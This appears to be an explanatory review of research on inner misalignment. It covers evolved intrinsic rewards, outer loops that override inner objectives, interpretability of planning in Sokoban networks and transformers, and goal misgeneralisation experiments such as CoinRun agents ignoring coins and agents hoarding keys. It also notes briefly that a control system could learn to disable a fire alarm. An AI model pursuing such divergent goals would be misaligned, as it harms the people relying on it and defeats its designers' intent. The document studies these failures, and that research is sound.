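| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
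| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, a little for eating | 408.7 |

An animal that cared only about worms got stuck and caught about one, while one that cared mostly about doing something new caught hundreds. The second animal was a full planner that computed the best course of action under its model, but the quantity it maximised was mostly not the one the outer process scored.

The fitness-based reward function was among the candidates in these searches, so the best one could not have scored worse. The informative results are the size of the difference and the content of the winning rewards. In the first two simulations the search was close to exhaustive, so a slow or ineffective outer process can't explain the difference. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), which used a different kind of search, also found reward functions that helped an agent learn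 better than the natural reward for its task did.

### Why a limited learner does better with a different reward

A reward function normally both defines success and guides the learner from moment to moment. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate the designer's goals from the goals the designer gives the agent, and claim that well-chosen internal rewards can improve the agent's performance by the designer's own standard. These rewards can help because real learners may have short lives, poor memories or wrong models, and rewarding useful steps along the way can make up for such limits.

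In an invented example, a squirrel can do one of three things on each step: eat a berry, which gives 1 unit of food; crack a nut, which gives nothing yet; or eat a nut it has cracked, which gives 3. Its fitness is the total amount of food it eats. Alternating between cracking and eating nuts gives 1.5 units per step, while eating only berries gives 1. But the squirrel looks only one step ahead. If its reward is simply food, it compares 1 for a berry with 0 for cracking a nut, and always eats berries.

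Suppose that selection adds an inner reward of 1.2 for cracking. The squirrel cracks a nut, eats it because 3 is more than 1.2, and then cracks another. It gets more food because it is no longer rewarded only for eating. A bonus of 2.9 would lead to the same behavior, so selection wouldn't favor either one. With a bonus above 3, the squirrel would crack nuts all day without eating any. Some reward functions in the box simulation failed in a similar way. Animals with these reward functions kept both boxes open more often than animals with the best one, but they didn't take the time to eat.

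So an inner reward can differ from fitness even when selection works perfectly. The outer process favours the divergent reward because it raises the outer score, whereas in the argument from what training leaves open, a wrong objective survives because it doesn't lower the training score. This is also a quantitative version of Demski's sparse-reward explanation, and it explains hunger and curiosity better than the idea that evolution failed to instil fitness as a goal.

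On the same account, the advantage disappears once the learner is good enough. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better by wanting as many descendants as possible than by valuing food and sex for their own sake. A squirrel that planned far ahead would alternate between cracking and eating nuts without any bonus. The mechanism therefore predicts less divergence in capable systems than in simple animals, other things being equal.

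It is hard to say how much less. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that in practice all reinforcement learning agents are limited in computation, data or what they can represent. A reward selected for a limited learner might also remain after the learner improves.

Designers can guide a learner without changing its goal by using "shaping rewards", which in the technical sense are extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. They are equivalent to giving the learner different starting estimates, which it gradually replaces through experience. But Singh and colleagues argue that this helps little when the learner can't reach the best policy. The worm-hunter needs a lasting reason to explore because its model stays wrong throughout its life, and for learners like it, the rewards that improve performance also change the goal.

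### When the environment changes

The argument about humans depends on what happens after a change such as contraception. A comparable change for squirrels would be a disease that left all the nuts empty, with every squirrel knowing it.

| Squirrel | Reward | Food per step, full nuts | Food per step, empty nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | Food | 1 | 1 |
| Looks one step ahead | Food, and 1.2 for cracking | 1.5 | 0 |
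| Plans far ahead | Food | 1.5 | 1 |
| Plans far ahead | Food, and 1.2 for cracking | 1.5 | 0 |

The squirrels with the bonus keep cracking empty nuts because each one gives them a reward of 1.2, compared with 1 for a berry. Foresight doesn't help, because a squirrel that plans ahead knows the nuts are empty and still prefers cracking them. The bonus was useful only because of the first squirrel's limits, but it does just as much harm to a squirrel without them.

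Singh and colleagues did not run this test. Their animals pursued boxes that stayed empty for the first half of life, which brought no fitness for 10,000 steps, but the search had scored each reward function on whole lives that included the switch. The behavior therefore prepared the animals for food that reliably came later. They also lost no food by pursuing empty boxes, since the world contained no other food. A proper test would require choosing the reward function in one environment and then moving the animals to another, where following it lowers their fitness.

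Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, ran a simulated population for much longer to test whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the agent's situation, and the other chose its actions and learned during life from those evaluations. So each agent was born with a standard of success and had to learn how to meet it. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them.

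Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It flourished for a long time but eventually died out. They connect its success with the Baldwin effect, in which behavior that early generations had to learn gradually becomes inborn, and its extinction with an effect they call shielding. Once good behavior is inborn, animals with a faulty standard still behave well, so selection against them weakens. The standard can then decay with little effect on behavior until the animals need to learn something new.

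This divergence has a different cause from the squirrel's. The standard drifts because selection no longer acts on it, which is closer to the case of two dials that always agree. One population's extinction can't show how common this is.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and that these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. An accurate standard was therefore fairly easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents inputs that were much harder to interpret, in abstract worlds with sixteen states and four actions. In some cases, the agents still evolved standards accurate enough for learning to increase their fitness. These standards also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made good behavior more likely.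 Helpful divergence therefore appears under simulated evolution as well as when a researcher searches through a list of rewards.

There is some evidence that a divergent inner reward need not stay fixed when the environment changes. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), a simulated population faced changes that threatened its survival. It abandoned a behavior that its reward function had at first favored but that proved harmful, and it responded appropriately to new objects. The agents' reward functions changed during continuous learning, without outside intervention. But the designers had included a way for the reward to change, so the result doesn't show that a system without one would recover.

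### A place made for the reward

Exhaustive search is feasible only for small sets of reward functions. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method that improves the reward step by step during the agent's life. Later researchers trained neural networks to produce the reward, as Zheng and colleagues did across a range of grid-world tasks in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). An "intrinsic" reward here comes from within the system instead of from the task.

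Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, apply the idea to a simulated robot arm that has to open windows, close drawers and so on. Their design has two loops:

1. A new policy starts on a task that it has to identify from experience, in episodes of 500 steps.
2. A recurrent network observes the policy's history and gives it a reward at every step. The policy learns from these rewards and not from those of the task.
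3. The outer loop adjusts the recurrent network so that policies trained this way earn more task reward over their lifetimes.

During this outer training, the score includes detailed feedback on progress, but the recurrent network receives only a sparse signal, such as a small penalty at the end of a failed episode. Like the policy in Leike's rewardless bandits, it has to learn a substitute for the missing feedback. In the harder version, the outer loop trains on ten kinds of task and the researchers evaluate on five others, so the learned reward has to work on new kinds of task. But the researchers compare how well policies learn with this reward and with the task's own. If a policy did badly on a new task, you could not tell from its score alone whether it had failed to learn or had learned to pursue the wrong thing.

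In nearly all these studies, the designers wrote a learner with a place for a reward function, and the outer process filled it. The worm-hunter that plans for novelty, for example, has an inner objective because its programmers gave it one, and the search chose the numbers. The results therefore show that an inner objective can differ in content from the outer one, but not that an inner objective will appear in a network where nobody made a place for it, such as the recurrent networks of Duan and colleagues.

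Batali and Grundy give a reason to think that every learner must have some innate standard. If experience changes an animal's behavior, some standard must guide the changes. The animal might have learned that standard, but then another standard guided that learning, so at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress. The argument is sound for animals that learn by trial and error from internal evaluations. But a frozen network could meet this requirement without an inner reward, by using a simpler fixed rule like the one that counts failures and switches arms after four.

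### An outer loop that overrides the inner objective

In the examples so far, the inner reward differed from the outer one because the difference helped. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a case in which the designers want the two to differ and the outer process works against them. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Designers can discourage the second by training the system to optimise only its current prediction. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this restriction still works when a second optimisation loop runs around the first.

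In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward on each step is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The learning algorithm counts only the current reward, so it should produce agents that defect, and an agent that defects passes the test.

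The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights, and then slightly alters every learner's settings, such as its learning rate. Agents almost never cooperated without this loop, but often did when it was added and the population was large. A second test, in which a learner had to make a poor prediction now to make a later one easier, had the same outcome. Adding the outer loop, with the reward and the inner learning rule unchanged, was enough to produce behavior that the inner rule was meant to exclude.

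Agents cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step, so the outer loop's longer horizon doesn't fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step as well, so it tends to have a higher reward when the outer loop compares scores. They support this with an exception among the ordinary learners, a Q-learner that had no outer loop and counted only present reward but kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. While it defects, it mostly sees defection following defection, which earns −0.5, so it underestimates the value of defecting and can keep cooperating despite its narrow objective.

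This is evidence against the stronger claim. The inner rule favoured defection, which lowered the outer score, but the outer loop often produced cooperation anyway. It could do this because it copied weights, which let it spread a cooperative policy directly, whatever the inner rule favoured. Natural selection can't spread a learned policy this way and can only change what animals are born with, including their rewards. Meta-RL is closer to population-based training in this respect, because the outer algorithm adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. An inner objective that greatly reduced reward during training would probably not last there, but one that increased reward, as the squirrel's did, could.

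Krueger and colleagues also tried to protect the inner restriction by moving the learners among parallel copies of the environment, so that when one agent cooperated, the next agent to arrive got the benefit. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner, and their readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and moving the learners around did not work well against it.

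## Whether a trained learner has an objective inside it

Unlike most of the learners in these simulations, the bandit and maze networks had no built-in place for an objective. If they didn't acquire one in training, they have no objective that could diverge from the outer reward, and the stronger claim fails for them. Their behavior on the training tasks can't show whether they acquired one, so some researchers have started looking inside trained networks.

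### Why behavior is not enough

For any way of behaving, one can invent a reward that makes it optimal. If $\pi(s)$ is the action a system takes in situation $s$, let

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any system, we can define a reward that it maximizes by doing whatever it already does. We can do this for a thermostat as well as for a chess master, so the existence of a reward that fits a system's behavior is no evidence that the system has an objective.

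Sensible candidates are also hard to tell apart, as doors and red things were in the mazes where every door was red.

One response is that a system has goals whenever we can predict its behavior well by assuming it has them. This is roughly the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On AXRP, Hubinger listed it among the existing approaches to defining optimization, but said that he and his co-authors had chosen a "very mechanistic" definition, which depends on what happens inside the system.

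A learner's internal mechanism matters because a stored habit can produce the same behavior as a search. Suppose one driver follows a navigation app and another follows a list of turns copied from it. On open roads they make the same turns. If a road is closed, the app finds another route, but the list no longer works. The app can also find a route to a new destination just as well once someone enters it, whereas changing any single entry in the list would not have the same effect.

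This suggests a criterion. A network has an inner objective if it contains an evaluation, meaning some internal quantity that ranks its options, and two things are true of it:

1. The evaluation predicts what the network chooses.
2. Altering the evaluation changes the choices coherently. The network then works towards whatever the altered evaluation ranks highest, across many situations and about as skilfully as before.

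The second condition is harder to meet. Damaging a network also changes its choices, but it usually takes the skill away too. Experimenters must also make sure they have altered a standard and not a belief. Changing the destination and moving a street on the app's map could each send the driver to the wrong place, but only the first changes the app's objective.

Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. Humans might not meet it, because presumably no part of the brain stores a single function for the rest to maximise. Excluding humans would be awkward for an argument whose main example is human. The looser criterion avoids this problem but is vague, because it doesn't specify how much of a network an experimenter may change before it counts as a different network.

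### Search and control

Demski's distinction between searchers, which compare options, and controllers, which steer by reacting, makes the problem worse. In *Selection vs Control*, he points out that a controller need not represent its utility (the quantity it tends to increase) anywhere. An observer has to infer it, and can measure the controller's success against various utility functions, none of which is the correct one. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, its behavior fits both the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the goal of switching as little as possible while keeping the room bearable.

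On a strict reading, then, a controller has no inner objective, so the stronger claim does not apply to it. But Demski did not want to reserve the word "optimisation" for search. He also remarked in the 2020 discussion that a circuit that reproduces a searching agent's choices without searching is just as concerning as the agent. For example, if a building's control system has learned to switch off the fire alarm, the people inside are in the same danger whether or not it compared alternatives first.

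This is right to the extent that the circuit reproduces those choices. In unfamiliar situations, a searcher and a controller will probably behave differently, because only the searcher can find a plan that training never reinforced. The controller has to rely on its reactions, though these can be very flexible, as the bandit networks show. So a controller can be dangerous without having an objective, but calling its behavior "pursuit of the wrong goal" may then be only a convenient summary.

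### An inner optimiser that fits data

The clearest case of optimisation inside a trained network comes from prediction. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each item is a list of numbers $s_t$, and a hidden matrix determines how one item leads to the next. To predict well, the network has to estimate this matrix from the items so far, with its weights fixed. A standard method is to look for the matrix $\Phi$ that minimises the squared error on the items already seen:

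$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on this quantity in its activations. They then checked whether training produces such layers:

- A trained single-layer network had almost exactly the weights that the proof describes, and reached the same error as one gradient step.
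- For deeper simplified networks, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss.
- They trained linear probes, which are simple models that try to read a given quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the next item more accurately from later layers and in longer sequences, as one would expect if each layer improves an estimate.
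- In a standard seven-layer transformer, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. They had tuned that algorithm for low error and not for resemblance to the network.

This is strong evidence of an inner optimisation process, and its objective closely matches the outer one. Both minimise squared prediction error, the outer optimiser over all sequences and the inner process over the items seen so far in one sequence.

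It tells us less about goals in the everyday sense. The inner objective measures how well an estimate fits some data and doesn't depend on how a prediction affects the world. A system that minimises this quantity has no reason to gather resources or resist correction.

It is also debatable whether the network contains the objective at all. Each gradient step has the form

$$\Phi\leftarrow\Phi+\eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}(s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'})\,s_{t'}^{\top}$$

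where $\eta$ is the step size. The squared error itself appears nowhere in this rule, only its derivative, which training has built into the weights. To make the network minimise the absolute error instead, a researcher would have to replace the rule, as there is no separate objective to edit. Forum readers of the paper disagreed about whether this counts as an optimiser. The sceptics argued that unless a system can adapt to a different objective, one can call any program an optimiser of whatever it happens to do. By the two-part criterion, the objective predicts the outputs very well, but the second condition remains unmet.

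Von Oswald and colleagues also found a small mismatch when they gave the trained networks a new kind of task. The sequence now consisted of questions, each followed by its answer, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and the network had to learn how each $x$ determines its $y$. It improved with more examples, but less than it could have. In training, every item had helped to predict the next, so the network also learned from unrelated pairs such as $y_1$ and $x_2$. With $n$ examples there are $n-1$ such pairs, and these can make its predictions worse for a while before the predictions improve.

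So the inner learner kept minimising the error that had mattered in training, even though part of that error was irrelevant to the task. This is a mild form of what the stronger claim predicts. But ordinary least squares that pairs the items the same way also gets temporarily worse in the same way, and it would be strange to say that least squares has the wrong goal.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

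A network that acts is a better place to look for a goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player solves a level by pushing every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Four boxes, four targets and a player can be arranged on an 8-by-8 board in about 17 trillion ways, without counting different wall layouts, so no network of ordinary size could store a solution for each.

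In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used this kind of variety to argue that an agent that can handle new layouts shows one of the characteristics of planning. Their network, the DRC, learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in planner. The version that later researchers examined has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, and each grid has one number for every square of the board.

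The DRC sees the whole board and has no hidden payouts to discover, so it isn't an inner learner like the bandit networks. It is still relevant because it can show whether rewarding actions is enough to produce a plan, and perhaps a goal, in a network that started with neither.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained a DRC for 250 million steps, then trained linear probes to predict, from its activity at each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate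 when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and the long way as planned. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long way.

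In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that probes were unnecessary because single channels hold the plan. For instance, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

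| What the experimenters altered | What they counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, Bush and colleagues | Level solved by the long way | 90.1–98.8%, depending on layer |
| Box's route, Bush and colleagues | Level solved by the long way | 56.2–80.6%, depending on layer |
| Either route, with random vectors | Level solved by the long way | 4.1–33.7% |
| Box probe, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Any of the alternative moves tried | 82.5% |
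| Agent probe, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Any of the alternative moves tried | 20.7% |
| Box channels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Any of the alternative moves tried | 86.3% |
| Agent channels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Any of the alternative moves tried | 53.2% |

The agent probe in the 2024 study predicted the agent's moves fairly well, but using it to alter the network's activity seldom changed those moves. Information that a probe can read from a network may therefore have little influence on what the network does.

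These interventions changed the agents' plans but not what they were working toward. The agents that Bush and colleagues diverted still put every box on a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. We would expect this if the plans serve an objective that the interventions left unchanged, so it is indirect evidence that such an objective exists. It doesn't show where the objective is or exactly what it covers.

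#### Walking in circles

The 2024 study also has an example of how behavior can mislead. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. Yet the trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. An observer might conclude that the agent doesn't have a goal of avoiding the step penalty, or that it has acquired a goal of walking.

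Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to plan. They found that its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle and improved faster than usual while it circled. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles. A six-step circle reduces the reward by 0.6, but it can prevent a push that would forfeit the 10. The circling seemed to disregard the reward, but it was mostly a way to earn more.

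#### A value function without the step cost

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. The 2025 analysis found more by examining the weights directly. In outline, the network plans like this:

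1. Some weights respond to the image of the board and start short paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights, the "plan extension kernels" of the title, lengthen these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry it back along the path and erase the part that leads to a dead end.
4. If two paths would send a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

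When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that let two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. The network had therefore been holding competing plans, which the earlier study had not found. They also erased what the 59 channels that store paths carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

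On their reading, the activity in the path channels is also a value function, an estimate of how good each move is. Targets make it positive, obstacles make it negative, and the network follows the higher values. They conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimiser and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step.

Suppose a box can reach its target in five pushes or in nine. The longer route adds at least 0.4 in step penalties, but the path channels don't record this difference. The network still generally takes the shorter route, because the shorter path needs fewer extensions, so it connects box and target first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

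This is only weak evidence of a divergent objective. In normal play the agent acts as if steps were penalized, and its preference for short paths comes from the speed of the process rather than from the values. Still, "connects first" is a proxy for "shorter", and the experimenters separated the two. They found the proxy by reading the weights, because in normal play the path that connects first is nearly always the shorter one.

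It also matters which evaluation a researcher examines. The DRC's designers gave it a second output that predicts future reward, so a value estimate found there is something they put in. The outer algorithm needs that output for training, but the output doesn't choose the moves. The path channels are a better candidate because they determine the next action.

But they don't meet the second condition. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. This changed the agent's skill but not its goal. The nearest thing to a goal in this account is the set of weights that start paths at targets. If these weights were changed to respond to a different kind of square, and the agent then delivered boxes there as reliably as before, that would be good evidence of an objective that can be separated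 from the skill that serves it.

The findings extend beyond a single training run. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports similar channels and kernels in four other networks. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man. But they leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments, and the DRC's grid of activity suits a board game unusually well.

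Researchers have not shown the same for meta-RL networks. The comparison by Mikulik and colleagues showed that bandit networks track what an optimal player would know, but not that they contain a standard experimenters could alter.

### What algorithm distillation does and doesn't involve

People have also claimed to find inner optimisers without looking inside the network. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the full training histories of reinforcement learning agents as they improved at various tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. When the transformer chose its own actions on a new task, it got better over successive episodes with its weights fixed. One commenter on an alignment forum called this a proof of concept for a powerful inner optimiser, and evidence that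 current architectures could easily end up with misaligned ones.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* disputes that the transformer had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm in any interesting sense. Its main example is the Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid where the agent must find an invisible goal. The "tasks" differ only in which of the 81 squares is the goal. Once the transformer's input contains an episode that ended in reward, there is nothing left to learn, because the goal is wherever that episode ended. The agent only needs a simple rule of returning to the rewarded square, or wandering if it hasn't found one yet.

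In the original paper's comparison, a transformer trained only on expert play did not learn new goals, which seems to count against this. But a plausible explanation is that experts always succeed, so their records contain no failures from which a network could learn to respond to a missing reward.

The simple rule is also a conjecture, since its proponent had not examined the network either, but it shows that the results don't require anything more sophisticated. According to the reply, strong evidence would be a transformer trained only in the Dark Room that learned, from its history alone, to collect keys and open boxes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their history, with no change to their parameters. Both the simple rule and a general learning algorithm would fit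 that definition.

Another complication in reading this case as inner misalignment is that the outer optimiser scored the transformer on predicting actions, not on reaching goals. A transformer that worked towards the task's reward would therefore already have an objective different from its training objective. One reader asked why the transformer was so bad at imitating the clumsy early stages of learning, which were also in its training data. This might be a sign of such an objective, but the same reader suggested that copying a successful run may simply be such an easy rule that it crowds out the imitation of failure.

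## Trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

The meta-RL experiments produced learners but gave no sign of a divergent goal. In a second group of experiments, from 2022 and later, agents skilfully pursue something other than the training reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, but most of these agents learn nothing while they do it. Showing that a learned learner has acquired its own goal would require both an inner learner and a divergent goal in one system, so we need to check whether each case included an inner learner.

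### Coins, gems and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first systematic demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

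They then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and 2% was enough to make the failure much rarer. Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2020 debate, repeated the experiment with Varma and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere in the level. They also made the coin invisible to agents trained only with the coin in its fixed position. Average reward hardly changed, so these agents had probably been hitting displaced coins by accident.

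Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Scattering the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner first loses little reward when the cheese is nearby, while an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level loses much more, which would explain the apparent conflict with the 2% in CoinRun.

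In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. It's hard to call this choice a mistake, since training never showed whether color or shape earned the reward. Leike's example of a yellow gem and a yellow star seems to come from an earlier version of this experiment.

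In the last game, the agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it collected. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the edge of the screen, which only show what it is carrying. This resembles the squirrel's bonus for cracking nuts, although nobody had built a place for such a bonus into this agent.

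#### What counts as pursuing a goal

To separate these failures from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the system is pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of each reward or rule before the path is observed. The goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new setting and the first explanation fits better on average. They computed both scores for a small grid world, and lower scores mean a better fit.

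| Policy in the new setting | Misfit as agent | Misfit as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99% |
| Behaves randomly away from its memorised path | 72 | 69 | 7% |

The method sorts these cases correctly, but it uses only behavior, so it would also count a stored table of moves that always led to the old location as an agent. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

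A further test on CoinRun shows that different parts of an agent may learn different goals. The training algorithm uses two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts reward. On 950 images, the critic predicted the most reward at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times. Neither output had learned about the coin. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right, so looking for the inner objective in the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of the agent's behavior.

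None of these agents was an inner learner. They were feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier moments, and their weights did not change during the tests, so they could not learn from missing coins. Langosco and colleagues write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues had a recurrent memory and failed in the same way, but they had little use for that memory because the rule for earning reward had never varied in training and the reward simply stayed at 0 when an agent missed a coin.

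### How rare the telling situations can be

The 2% result raises the question of how often training must separate a proxy from the true goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) partly answer this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for the proxy can fall short on the true goal by more than some amount $C$. In every other level, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels after deployment.

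Training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, where returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most $\alpha$ in training, because it loses nothing on the other levels. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may therefore stop at this policy, which can lose more than $\beta C$ after deployment. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the policy would lose at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 after deployment.

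Their remedy changes what training aims at. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the return it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary finds the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner. In the main setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$, its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

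In grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training methods were more resistant to it but still sometimes failed, though the more advanced ones failed less often.

The first theorem proves only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, since it leaves out the inductive biases that determine whether training finds such a policy. The second requires designers to be able to generate the unusual levels and to have a reward they trust on those levels. Its guarantee is also weaker for inner learners, because even the best bandit player has some regret from trying bad arms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version for partly observed tasks that allows for this unavoidable regret, but it also leaves more room for a policy that loses reward for another reason.

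### Which wrong goal an agent acquires

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied whether anyone can predict which goal an agent will acquire when several fit its training. In small mazes with coloured shapes, an agent earned 1 for reaching its goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal each, then trained copies of each on one of eight second goals, which made 108 agents. Further agents that had also seen a worthless distractor object in training brought the total to 298.

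For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, in 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training says nothing about such choices. They checked whether one score per object could summarise them, so that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If a cross scores one point more than a diamond, and a diamond one more than a ring, the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 73% of the time and over the ring 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, and these correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. The preferences were thus fairly coherent, but even a moth that is drawn more strongly to brighter lamps would show this kind of coherence.

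Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. In the maze with the gem, colour had mattered more. So the 89% there reflects something specific to yellow gems and red lines, or to that network, rather than a general rule about how agents generalise.

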